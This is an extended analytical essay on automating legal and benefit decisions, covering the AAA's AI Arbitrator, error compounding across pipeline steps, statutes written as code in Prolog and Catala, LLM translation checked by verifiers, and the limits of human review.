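The July 2026 release notes describe what can go wrong between components. In some cases, the award step could use an unfinished analysis of the issues. Arbitrators could also move on to the amounts without first giving the required feedback on key issues. The software's assistant, which answers questions about the documents, sometimes returned the same answer for different documents. The AAA reports that it has fixed all three problems.

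Other faults were still unresolved when the AAA published the notes. A page of case highlights could wrongly show that the claimant had not submitted a position statement, and the issue analysis or the case summary might not appear. The AAA asked users who had these problems to contact it so that it could confirm that the arbitrator had all the relevant information.

None of these is an error of legal reasoning. A program that analyses contracts perfectly will still contribute to a wrong award if the next program reads its output before it is complete, and testing the two programs separately would not reveal the problem. The agency in Nadia's case would likewise have to test both its five steps and the connections between them. But the AAA could give a precise description of these faults because its system has named stages. With an end-to-end program, it might have known only that some awards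 looked odd.

### Scope, training and the claimed savings

The tool at first handled only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. The AAA has since added commercial disputes. According to the release notes, the platform handles only claims for money and cannot be used for binding awards in California.

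According to National Law Review, the AAA says it trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards and refined it with the help of arbitrators and construction lawyers. The consultancy McKinsey, which helped develop the system, describes building the experts' method into the software step by step so that it would follow the logic of an arbitration. Past construction awards are a sensible source for a tool that handles construction disputes, but they give less reason to trust it with a dispute over a software licence.

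The American Arbitration Association's website advertises costs 35 to 45 per cent lower and results 20 to 25 per cent faster, by its own figures. In October 2025, before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed the same gain in speed, and cost savings of 35 per cent or more, to "early testing" on construction disputes. The website now calls the figures early results and displays them beside a description that covers commercial cases, which the tool did not yet accept in May 2026.

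Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the AAA projects an award within 30 to 45 days for a typical low-value case on documents, which would otherwise take 60 to 75. Going from 60 days to 30, or from 75 to 45, cuts the time by 50 or 40 per cent, about twice the gain given on the AAA's website. The rules also allow a much slower case. If both sides use all the time they have, the respondent's answer and the three submissions take 40 business days and the award another five, a total of nine weeks, not counting the feedback stage. The projection may assume that parties file early, or it may count from a later date.

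Savings in time and money are not evidence that the awards are right, and no independent body appears to have published a test of whether they are. The law firm Travers Smith observed that the reliability of the software's outputs in practice remained to be seen, and that parties would want to know whether arbitrators had confirmed or overturned its decisions. The AAA's product page doesn't give the number of cases decided or the share of drafts that arbitrators changed. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a decision in Canada has set aside an award for overreliance on AI, so courts may also become interested in the share of drafts that arbitrators change.

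The share of drafts that arbitrators change would be hard to interpret by itself. If they changed one in fifty, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might be skimming them. A better test would give the same closed file to two arbitrators, only one of whom gets the draft, and have a panel compare the awards without knowing about this difference. Until somebody does this, the most candid assessment may be *The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece on the American Arbitration Association's own website. Its author supports the project but does not know whether AI can decide any disputes yet, and thinks the only way to find out is to try.

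### How errors add up along a chain

A chain can be much less reliable than any of its steps. Suppose a system has five steps, and each does its own job correctly in 98 per cent of cases. If errors are independent and nobody catches any, the share of cases in which all five steps are right is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.904

so about 9.6 per cent of cases contain at least one error. Among 10,000 claims, that is roughly 960. Now suppose a check after every step catches half of that step's errors. Each step then lets an error through in 1 per cent of cases, and 1 − 0.99⁵ leaves about 4.9 per cent of cases with an error, or 490 claims.

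An end-to-end program that is right 95 per cent of the time would therefore be more accurate than the unchecked chain and nearly as accurate as the checked one. Dividing a decision into steps lets people check for errors between them, but it improves accuracy only if they catch some.

The arithmetic also helps an agency decide where to put its people. Finding facts is often harder than adding them up, so suppose that step is right only 90 per cent of the time, while each of the other four is right 98 per cent of the time. Without checks, 17 per cent of cases would contain an error. One caseworker who caught half the fact-finding errors, for example by asking claimants about doubtful payments, would reduce this to 12.4 per cent. Four caseworkers who each caught half the errors in one of the other steps would reduce it only to 13.5 per cent.

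These sums overstate the number of wrong outcomes in one respect, because many errors are harmless. For example, Nadia would still have qualified if the program had misread her wages as 455 euros. The sums may also understate the damage, because after an early error, every later step can be carried out correctly and still rest on a false premise.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the steps fail independently, meaning that one step's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. This assumption is wrong when steps share data or a model. If a bank's data feed leaves out the payers' names, the program that labels Nadia's payments makes mistakes, and a second program that checks the labels against the same feed doesn't catch them. Similarly, when one language model summarises a contract, analyses it and reviews the analysis, and it misreads a clause in the summary,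 it probably won't catch the mistake in the review.

The table shows how much this matters for the chain of five steps at 98 per cent.

| Assumption | Cases with an uncaught error |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no checks | 9.6% |
| Independent errors, checks catch half | 4.9% |
| Half of the errors are ones the checker shares and never catches, and it catches half of the rest | 7.3% |
| All five steps fail in exactly the same cases, no checks | 2.0% |

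In the last row, errors affect fewer cases because they coincide. But in those cases every step is wrong in the same direction, so nothing in the file contradicts the outcome. An official who looks for disagreement between the steps will find none and may take the agreement as confirmation.

A checking program from a different supplier may still make the same errors as the program it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Engelland (2026), writing for Thomson Reuters about AI advice to executives, concludes that designers should preserve disagreement between models instead of merging their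 answers into one. The best check on a program is often someone with different information, such as Nadia, who can't audit software but knows that she has to repay her brother.

### Several models instead of one

Researchers have nevertheless had some success in dividing legal decisions among several language models, or several copies of one, which they call agents. Each agent has a role and a limited task. He, Cao and colleagues tested such a design in *AgentsCourt* (2024) on 420 Chinese judgments. Agents for the two sides debate the case, another looks up statutes and earlier cases, and an agent acting as judge writes the decision. The clearest gain over earlier methods was in citing the correct articles of law. The F1 score, which rises when a system finds the right articles and falls when it adds wrong ones, improved by 8.6 per cent in trials and 9.1 per cent in appeals.

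*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) separates the steps further. One agent reads the case from the prosecution's side and another from the defence's, and each extracts facts and applicable statutes without seeing the other's work. A program then checks whether the two accounts are logically consistent with the law, which is written as formulas, and a final model puts the result into words. The paper reports that this system did better on public test cases than advanced models working alone, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4.

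It is hard to tell how much of these gains comes from the division of labour. AgentsCourt also looks up legal sources, which would help a single model too, and a debate between agents uses more computing than one answer. A fair comparison would give the single model the same sources and computing. Both designs are also tested on past judgments, so a high score means agreement with the courts' decisions, including any wrong ones.

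These systems also have no people between the steps, so they are closed as tested. But an open system could use some of their output. If the prosecution's and defence's agents extract different facts from the same file, a human judge can use the difference to decide where to start reading.

More agents also mean more hand-offs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of such systems into 14 types. Most of the systems they studied were built for tasks outside the law. Some failures arise when one agent ignores or withholds information that another needs, and others when the final check is missing or superficial. The AAA found similar faults in its own software.

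### The same rulings, seen by different people

Computer scientists call two systems behaviourally equivalent when the same inputs produce the same outputs. Blass argues in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* that whether two systems are equivalent depends on who is observing and what that observer counts as an output. A parent knows whether they washed a glass by hand or used the dishwasher, but it makes no difference to the child who takes the clean glass from the cupboard. If the AAA swapped its summary program for a better one and every award stayed the same, whether anything had changed for the parties would likewise depend on what they counted as an output.

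Two different processes cannot be equivalent to an observer who sees everything, because that observer would notice if one replaced the other. Blass thinks courts are watched this closely, since litigants, lawyers, journalists and voters each see a different part of what courts do and together miss very little. A claim that a new component "works the same way" therefore always leaves out what at least one of these groups sees.

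Blass offers a test for whether the old process and the new one are equivalent to one observer, the legal system. They are equivalent unless a party could appeal because of the difference between them. But this test misses many differences that the parties would notice. Two letters might refuse Nadia's claim on identical grounds, one after a caseworker phoned her and the other after no contact. Unless the law entitled her to the call, she could not appeal over its absence, but she would notice it.

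Blass argues that much of the writing on computer judges considers only rulings and the reasoning behind them. Volokh, for example, proposes judging a computer by how persuasive its opinions are. A program could pass that test and still change what the public learns about a case or how the parties can take part in it. Blass groups such trade-offs by whether they concern access to information, reasoning, outcomes or process.

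Some of the changes come from people adapting to the new component. An American law of 1984 restricted judges' discretion in order to make sentences more equal. Blass describes how the law unexpectedly affected prosecutors and defendants, as most defendants began to accept plea deals instead of going to trial and facing a sentence under the new guidelines.

Parties to an arbitration have begun to adapt as well. In *Arbitration* (2026), the law firm Dechert advises them to organise their submissions for "AI readability", with clear headings, concise statements and exhibits in a logical order. This may be harmless, since human arbitrators would also welcome such submissions. The Resolution Simulator is more concerning. According to the American Arbitration Association's announcement (2026), it applies the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator to one party's submissions and returns a simulated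 decision. Dechert suggests using it for a trial run. A party can then learn which arguments work on the software before it files, which gives it an advantage over an opponent who cannot afford the simulator or has not heard of it. Comparing only the awards would not reveal this advantage.

Other changes favour the parties, such as showing both sides a summary of what the system has understood and asking for corrections, which human arbitrators rarely do. Bridget McCormack, the head of the AAA, cites research showing that people accept an outcome more readily when they feel understood. Feeling understood is a benefit even if the award is the same, although a system could make people feel understood and still get the law wrong.

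Replacing the language model raises a question of consent. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* compares the choice of model with the choice of an arbitrator, which parties care about a great deal. The AAA's rules guarantee that the rules in force on the day of filing will govern the case, but they don't guarantee that the software will stay the same, so the AAA could update the program between a party's submission and the draft award. The AAA could resolve the question of consent by keeping each case on the version it started with, or by telling both parties about a change and letting them comment on a new summary.

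### Hybrid systems and lock-in

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, expected courts to develop in roughly this direction. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019), he studied how Facebook and Twitter controlled hate speech, where software handled an enormous volume of posts and people decided the cases it could not settle. He concluded that replacing human courts was a distant prospect, and that hybrid systems of machines and people were the predictable future of adjudication. He saw some hope in such systems if they were done well.

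Wu's model sends some cases to software and others to people, whereas the AI Arbitrator sends every case through both. Sorting saves more labour, but it depends on the software recognising hard cases. Nadia's case looked easy because her two payments added up to more than the limit. The fact that made it hard was in her text messages, which the software did not have. A system that sends people only the cases it marks as difficult would have refused her as quickly as the original program did, unless it treated an unexplained payment as a reason to stop.

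Rebecca Crootof was more worried than Wu. In her 2019 reply to him, *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, she argued that a hybrid could combine the weaknesses of people and machines as well as their strengths. People may trust the software too much or too little, and a badly designed interface can undermine both the people and the software. The AAA's screen that let arbitrators skip the required feedback is a small example of bad interface design.

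Her main warning was about the long run. A rule or procedure takes on a new kind of permanence once someone translates it into an algorithm. Courts that follow precedent already change slowly, and she feared that hybrid systems would slow them further, until the law stagnated and judges lost some of their legitimacy.

Components offer some protection against this, since an agency can replace the one that contains an outdated rule. But they can also cause lock-in through the results they exchange. In Nadia's agency, every step after the second expects one of four labels. If parliament decided that money from an online appeal should count in part, the agency would have to add a label, write a rule for it, change the calculation and the letter, and train its caseworkers. To avoid that work, it may well ask parliament to treat the money as a gift instead, in which case the software's design would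 influence the law.

In arbitration, lock-in could come from the training material. A model trained on 1,500 past awards will tend to draft awards that follow earlier decisions. An arbitrator who takes a new view of a standard clause has to rewrite the draft within five business days, while one who shares the old view only has to approve it. If the AAA later trained the system on the resulting awards, the old view would look even more dominant than it was. The AAA could partly counteract this by keeping the passages arbitrators rewrote separate from the text they merely approved, and giving the rewritten passages more weight in training.

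## Statutes written as executable rules

Two of the five steps in Nadia's rebuilt system, choosing the rule and applying it, depend on a rule engine. The engine is ordinary software, but the code it runs is hard to write because someone has to set down what the statute means, and even two sentences of law require several decisions.

### A rule with an exception

Suppose the statute behind Nadia's benefit also says: "A claimant must report a change in income within 14 days. A claimant who reports later loses the benefit for that month, unless there was a reasonable excuse for the delay." In readable pseudo-code, this becomes:

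```
delay = day_of_report - day_of_change

if delay is 14 days or less:
    pay the benefit
else if reasonable_excuse is "yes":
    pay the benefit
else if reasonable_excuse is "no":
    stop the benefit for this month
else:
    send the file to a caseworker
```

In May, Nadia's hours change on the 4th and she reports it on the 15th. The delay is 11 days, so the program pays without needing a value for `reasonable_excuse`. In September, her hours change on the 1st, she is in hospital from the 5th to the 12th, and she reports the change on the 21st. The delay is 20 days, so the outcome depends on `reasonable_excuse`. The program can store the dates of her hospital stay, but it can't calculate whether eight days in hospital excuse a report that came six days late. A caseworker has to decide that and enter "yes" or "no" before the program can finish.

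The agency could replace this judgement with a rule of thumb, such as accepting any hospital stay of three days or more. That would be quick, but a claimant who had spent the same weeks nursing a dying parent would lose the benefit.

Other lines of the code also involve choices. If Nadia's hours change on 1 September and she reports on the 15th, the subtraction gives 14 days and she is in time. If the day of the change counts as the first day, she is a day late. The statute doesn't specify which count is right. A programmer might also drop the last branch and treat everything except "yes" as "no". That would shorten the code, but Nadia would lose her September benefit before anyone had looked at her hospital papers.

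### British nationality in Prolog

Programmers met these problems more than forty years ago. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Under the Act's first provision, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if, at the time of birth, their father or mother is a citizen or settled there. The Prolog version looks much like the statute, with a conclusion ("x is a British citizen") followed by a list of conditions.

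That first version conflicted with other parts of the Act. A later section makes a man the father of only his legitimate children, and another lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. Whether someone is a parent therefore depends on the date, so the team had to revise every rule that used the word "parent".

Abandoned babies were harder to handle because the Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". The program treated anything it could not prove as false. COHUBICOL's assessment of the program notes that the team thought this acceptable because legislation often lists all the cases in which a term applies. The method also suits a baby whose parents nobody can trace. But Robert Kowalski, a member of the team, pointed out in *The Treatment* that it turns every "if" into "only if", whether or not that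 is what the law means. If a statute gives bus passes to people over 65 and the program contains nothing else on the subject, it will refuse a pass to a disabled passenger of 40 who qualifies under another statute. Applied to Nadia's September report, the same method would treat an excuse that nobody has examined as if it did not exist.

The team also had to decide when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. The Act implies that this happens at birth, but the date of birth may be unknown, so the program used the date the baby was found. Sergot and colleagues called this a reasonable approximation, and it probably is, although Parliament never enacted it.

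For vague terms such as "good character", the team let the program give a conditional answer, for example "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". This is more accurate than a yes or a no, and an official can see from it exactly what remains to be decided. The team showed the program to Home Office officials in January 1984, but it was an experiment and they never meant to develop it into a working service.

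### Lawyers and programmers at one desk

The pseudo-code for Nadia's reporting rule checks for an excuse before it stops the benefit, while the statute states the general rule first and the exception second. Anyone can still match the code to the law when the law is two sentences long, but a lawyer soon can't when the law is a tax statute whose exceptions come pages later.

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that keeps the statute's order. Its main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts up to $250,000 of profit from the sale of a main home if the seller has owned and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly, if either spouse meets the ownership condition, both meet the residence condition and neither has used the exemption in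 the past two years. If a couple fails that test, their limit is the sum of the limits each spouse would have if unmarried.

Suppose a couple sells their house at a profit of $400,000. If both lived there for three years and neither has used the exemption recently, the limit is $500,000 and they owe no tax. If only the wife lived there, she can exempt $250,000 and he can exempt nothing, so $150,000 is taxable. A programmer who stopped reading the statute after the $250,000 limit would write a program that taxes $150,000 in both cases.

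In Catala, the programmer writes the general rule and attaches exceptions to it. Heydari and Leowald (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop* that if only one exception applies, it replaces the general result. If two apply at once, the program reports a conflict, and if neither the rule nor any exception covers the case, it reports an empty result. A conflict may point to an ambiguity in the statute, and an empty result may point to a gap. An ordinary chain of "if" and "else" statements hides the conflict because the program follows only the first branch that matches.

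To write a program in Catala, a lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together, article by article, and write the code for each passage beneath it. Lawyers also helped choose the language's keywords and preferred full words to the symbols that programmers like. According to the project's website, the finished text can be turned into a PDF for lawyers to read. While coding French family benefits in this way, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official program.

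They also proved mathematically that the central steps of Catala's compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, preserve the code's meaning. The proof starts from the code, so it does not cover mistakes the lawyer and programmer made in reading the statute.

### What governments run today

Sarah Lawsky, an American tax law scholar quoted by Mélès in *Logique et linguistique de l'informatisation du droit*, observes that tax law has existed as computer code for years, so the question is now how to write it as code, not whether to. Much of that code is old. France calculates its income tax with a program in a language that the tax authority designed for itself in 1990, and *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes the program as harder and harder to maintain. Merigoux and colleagues counted 80,000 lines in that language and another 6,000 in C. In a lecture, *Turning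 Tax Law into Computer Code*, Merigoux (2022) listed the French family benefits fund's program at 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a language from 1959.

The French tax authority, the DGFiP, has a public project to write the income tax rules in Catala. Its labels for open tasks include "interpretation required", "not validated" and "next pair programming". These labels suggest that the work is careful but still some way from producing a program that assesses anyone's tax.

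OpenFisca, free software that also began in France, holds tax and benefit rules as public code. Exceeds AI, a site that automatically summarises programmers' work, lists updates to the French version for the benefit rates of April 2026, so people are still maintaining it. OpenFisca powered Mes Aides, an online simulator that a French government incubator launched in 2014 to help people find benefits they had not claimed. According to Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022), the simulator became part of a broader platform in 2020 after disputes within government over who had authority for it. A simulator is a sensible place to try out coded law before relying on it for decisions, because a wrong estimate may discourage someone from applying but does not stop anyone's payments.

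### Programmers as rule-makers

Citron objects that programmers make new rules when they translate existing ones into code. US law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions, which would subject the people they protect to a harsher rule than the one Congress passed. An agency that changes a rule openly usually has to publish a proposal and take comments, but nobody comments on a change made in code. Programmers also lack the legislature's authority and usually know little about welfare policy.

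Some of these rules are in the application form rather than the rule engine. In 2005, Florida's online application for public assistance had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, although state law allowed such applications. The form was the only way to apply, so staff could not override the omission. Automation can also influence policy. Citron cites a legal services worker in Massachusetts who said that computer specialists had talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

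*The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes most of the erroneous rules in benefit systems to mistakes or inattention, not intent. The problem has outlasted the systems Citron studied. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the law and an algorithm that profiled unemployed people in Poland. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes "invisible policymaking" in US agencies that require officials to evaluate claims through digital systems.

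The usual reply is that agencies should publish the code and its tests, so that outsiders can see the choices. *Rules, Computation and Politics* reports that researchers in France could not get the source code for housing benefit, so they rebuilt the calculation themselves and met the officials who write the housing rules. They found three kinds of choice that developers make without anyone noticing, which they call imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". They also found that nobody in the administration had an overview of the whole field of law. The French tax authority did publish its source code for income tax. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* reports that this allowed researchers to produce a complete formal version and to work out general properties of the tax with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions.

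Publishing the code is a good way to expose omissions. If the food stamp rules were in a Catala file with the code under each paragraph, the missing exceptions would show up as six passages of law with no code beneath them, and a welfare lawyer could spot them in minutes. The agency could also test the program on one invented claimant for each exception. Both methods fail if the published code is not the code that runs, or if nobody updates it when the law changes, as happened with an Australian system for job-seekers.

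Publication works less well where the statute is silent. Anyone can read in Sergot's paper that an abandoned baby becomes a citizen on the day of discovery, but publishing that choice does not give it Parliament's authority. An agency could publish draft code and take comments before using it, which would restore some of the procedure that Citron says automation bypasses. That would be slow, so it makes most sense for choices that could change many people's payments, which probably include how a program counts 14 days but usually not the order of the questions on a form.

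### A language model translates, a program calculates

Writing law as code by hand takes expert time, and researchers now want language models to do the translation. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026) presents a design called "Amortized Intelligence" that does this for commercial contracts. Sójka and Kowalczyk work for Delos AI, which runs the system on more than 150 agreements.

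A large language model translates each contract once, converting the clauses that contain calculations or conditions into a graph of formal rules. Software tests the graph on invented cases, and a legal engineer compares it with the contract. For each later case, such as a freight bill, a small, cheap language model picks the relevant clause and passes the facts to a conventional program, which calculates the result and records how it got there. The small model then puts the result into words. If the parties amend a clause, only that clause needs a new translation, and the program uses the version in force on the date of the event.

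The test used four real contracts and 400 invented events, 100 per contract. A separate program produced the correct answers, using an interpretation supplied by lawyers and domain experts. The competing models reread the whole contract for every event.

| System | Health plan | Energy supply | Logistics | Municipal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized design | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99.5% |
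| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 91% | 99% | 46% | 95% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 100% | 45% | 93% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 91% | 30% | 96% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 74% | 100% | 22% | 36% | 58.0% |

The new design also processed about a tenth as much text as GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning, the best of the competing models. But one contract, the logistics agreement, accounts for 13 of the 17 percentage points by which it beat that model. On the other three contracts, GPT-5.2 averaged 95 per cent. The logistics agreement has 76 possible branches and price brackets, and the models typically chose the wrong branch and then calculated correctly, for example by charging a heavier shipment at the rate for a lighter one. This matters for agencies because benefit law also has many branches.

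The comparison has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. The company tested its own product on contracts it already handled. A rival given only the relevant clauses would have been stronger, and newer models may do better. More importantly, the 99.5 per cent measures how well the system runs a contract once it has been translated. It is little evidence of how often a language model translates a contract wrongly, and Sójka and Kowalczyk give no error rate for that step.

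### What a checking program can prove

Heydari and Leowald want to check the translation of statutes into code. Their slogan, borrowed from mathematical AI, is "LLM proposes, verifier disposes". A language model translates the statute into an extended version of Catala that can also express duties, permissions and prohibitions. A small program, the verification kernel, then accepts the translation or returns it with a description of the error. Once accepted, the coded rules can be run on individual cases, and the language model explains each result using the record of the steps.

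The kernel first checks for category mistakes, such as adding a date to a sum of money, and for gaps and conflicts. It can also prove that a statement holds in every case. To prove that nobody's tax is negative, for example, it uses a solver to search for a taxpayer whose tax is below zero. If the solver shows that no such taxpayer can exist, the statement is true of the coded rules. If it finds one, that case shows the programmers what is wrong.

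One of the paper's own examples shows that code can pass the kernel's checks and still misstate the law. Under German civil law, a period triggered by an event starts the next day. If a letter arrives on 10 March 2026 and the recipient has a month to object, the last day is Friday, 10 April. Suppose the language model wrongly counts the day of arrival, which makes the last day 9 April. In the paper, the kernel proves that the deadline never falls before the event and that moving it past a weekend or holiday never makes it earlier. Both statements are also true of the faulty version, so it would pass the proofs, and an agency that used it would reject an objection filed on the last lawful day. A worked example from a legal commentary would expose the mistake, which is why the proposal also includes such tests.

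The kernel checks less when a legal term is open to interpretation. American courts use five factors to decide whether an activity affects trade between the states enough for Congress to regulate it. The kernel can require the analysis to cover all five in the right order, but the language model still decides whether growing a plant at home is "economic in nature". Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this and say they have not benchmarked the design against other systems.

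Early results for translating statutes into code are modest. In a test on French tax law, 88.8 per cent of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote was syntactically valid, meaning that it followed the language's grammar, but grammatical code can still state the wrong rule. The paper that cites this test suggests generating hundreds of thousands of test cases automatically. This would find many conflicts and gaps, but someone would still need to know the correct answers to identify errors.

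### The case for running without supervision

Like some agencies, Sójka and Kowalczyk argue that there are too many cases for people to review. They therefore want systems for high-stakes adjudication that run without human supervision, and they name social insurance claims as one possible use. But in an appendix to the same paper, they state that human review is "mandatory" before a translation goes into use. The two positions are compatible if people review the translation once but not the individual cases.

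That trade-off makes sense for freight bills. A legal engineer who spends a day on one contract has checked the rules behind every bill under it, and a customer who gets a wrong bill has its own records and accountants. A list of possible errors shows that Nadia's claim is different.

| Error in Nadia's case | Would a formal check find it? |
|---|---|
| The code pays below 900 euros and refuses above 900, with no rule for exactly 900 | Yes, as a gap |
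| Two exceptions give different amounts for the same claim | Yes, as a conflict |
| The code counts loans as income | Only if a test case contains a loan |
| The code is right, but the file lists her brother's loan as wages | No |
| A caseworker enters "no" for a reasonable excuse that most people would accept | No |

The third error is a fault in the translation, and the engine will repeat it in every case until somebody corrects it, as the paper acknowledges. A language model that reads the statute afresh each time might count the loan as income in one case and not in the next, and that inconsistency could make someone suspicious. The rule engine would make the same mistake for every borrower, so its records would show no such inconsistency.

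Nadia lost her benefit because of the fourth error, and the test of the amortized design could not have detected an error of this kind, because the facts of every event were already settled. One health insurance event describes a child who receives "medically necessary" care, but a real dispute may be entirely about whether the care was necessary. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, note that training a model on more legal text does not help it establish whether a person was in a certain place at a certain time. When the evidence does not settle a fact, the law has rules, often unwritten, on who must prove what, and a system that fills in the missing fact skips those rules.

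The amortized design made two mistakes in 400 events, neither of them in the formal engine. The small language model chose the wrong clause once and passed on incomplete facts once. At the same rate, an agency with a million claims a year would make 5,000 wrong decisions, each with a record showing a correct calculation. The design also does not yet handle open standards such as "reasonable care", so it could not apply the reporting rule to Nadia's stay in hospital unless a person supplied the answer.

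A formal check could still help with facts by enforcing the "unknown" label in Nadia's rebuilt system. The agency could require each fact to carry its source, such as an employer's payslip or the claimant's confirmation, and program the engine not to calculate without it. This would have given Nadia a reason to send the text messages about the loan, although the engine could not determine whether they were genuine.

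## What a human reviewer catches and misses

A rule engine can require a source for every fact, but a caseworker still has to judge the evidence. Agencies also expect caseworkers to notice the software's errors. Whether they notice depends largely on which cases they see and what they can find out in the time they have.

### Four forms of review

| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | Time | Power to override |
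|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every case | The proposed outcome, and the file if the reviewer opens it | Often only minutes, because every case needs a signature | Yes, before the decision goes out |
| Handling exceptions | Only the cases that the software marks as doubtful | Longer, because there are fewer cases | Yes, before the decision goes out |
| Sampling | A small share of the decisions, usually after they have gone out | As long as a proper audit takes | Only by reopening the case |
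| Acting on request | The file and anything the affected person adds | Longer, but weeks or months after the decision | Usually, unless the reviewer has to use the same software |

A human arbitrator checks and approves every draft award from the AI Arbitrator, with up to five business days for each. Court staff often have far less time. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 debt cases a year in which a creditor requests a default judgment, usually because the debtor has not responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

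Having people handle only the exceptions saves time, but as Nadia's claim showed, software may not recognise a doubtful case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system can also detect high uncertainty and still carry on, especially if it has no explicit mechanism for handing the case over.

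Sampling is better for measuring errors than for correcting them. If 5 per cent of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain about five of the 500 mistakes. The agency can then estimate the error rate, but only roughly, since five errors in 100 could mean a true rate from about 2 to 11 per cent. A sample of that size would miss a fault that affects one claim in a thousand about nine times in ten. The EDPS adds that the sampled decisions have usually taken effect already, and that people outside the sample may never learn of a mistake in their case.

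A reviewer who reconsiders a decision at the affected person's request may be the best informed, because that person can supply information missing from the file. But this form of review helps only people who object. It is the main form left in Australian aged care, where the department removed assessors' power to override the system.

### When review leaves fewer errors

Reviewers correct wrong outcomes, but they sometimes change right ones too. Let e be the share of the system's outcomes that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and f the share of right outcomes that the reviewer wrongly changes. The share of wrong outcomes after review is

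e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

where the first term counts the errors the reviewer misses and the second the errors the reviewer adds.

Suppose the system decides 10,000 claims and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, and the reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the errors but wrongly changes 2 per cent of the right decisions. Of the system's 500 errors, the reviewer corrects 200 and misses 300. The reviewer also wrongly changes 190 of the 9,500 right decisions, which leaves 490 wrong decisions, or 4.9 per cent. Reading 10,000 files and changing 390 decisions has reduced the number of errors by ten.

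Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more outcomes than he or she spoils, which means

ed > (1 − e)f, or d/f > (1 − e)/e

| System's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to change a wrong outcome than a right one |
|---|---|
| 20% | more than 4 |
| 10% | more than 9 |
| 5% | more than 19 |
| 1% | more than 99 |

The reviewer in the example is 20 times more likely to change a wrong outcome than a right one, which is only just enough for review to reduce errors. If the agency improved the software until it was wrong in 2 per cent of cases and kept the same reviewers, 3.2 per cent of cases would be wrong after review. As the software gets more accurate, reviewers must be better to avoid adding more errors than they correct.

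One way to improve this is to send reviewers only the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software can select 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, and those 2,000 contain 300 of the 500 errors. The same reviewer would correct 120 of these errors and wrongly change 34 correct outcomes, for a net gain of 86, compared with ten from reviewing every claim. The reviewer would also read only a fifth as many claims. The other 200 errors would go out without review.

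The formula also gives all errors equal weight. If missing an error does w times as much harm as overturning a correct decision, review is worthwhile when w × e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f. An agency may reasonably think it much worse to leave Nadia without food money than to overpay someone by 450 euros, in which case it can accept reviewers who are often too generous.

### The evidence from medicine and from risk scores

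Governments started to require human review without knowing d or f. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms.

A common explanation for a low d is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In one study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by software. When the suggested rating was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. In another study, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for invented patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood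 explanation.

Judges seem harder to influence, at least with risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and finds that the scores have had modest effects at most. Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where an algorithm recommended some offenders for alternatives to prison. Its influence declined over time, and judges often departed from its advice. When they did, they tended to give Black offenders longer sentences, which suggests that some overrides made the outcome less fair.

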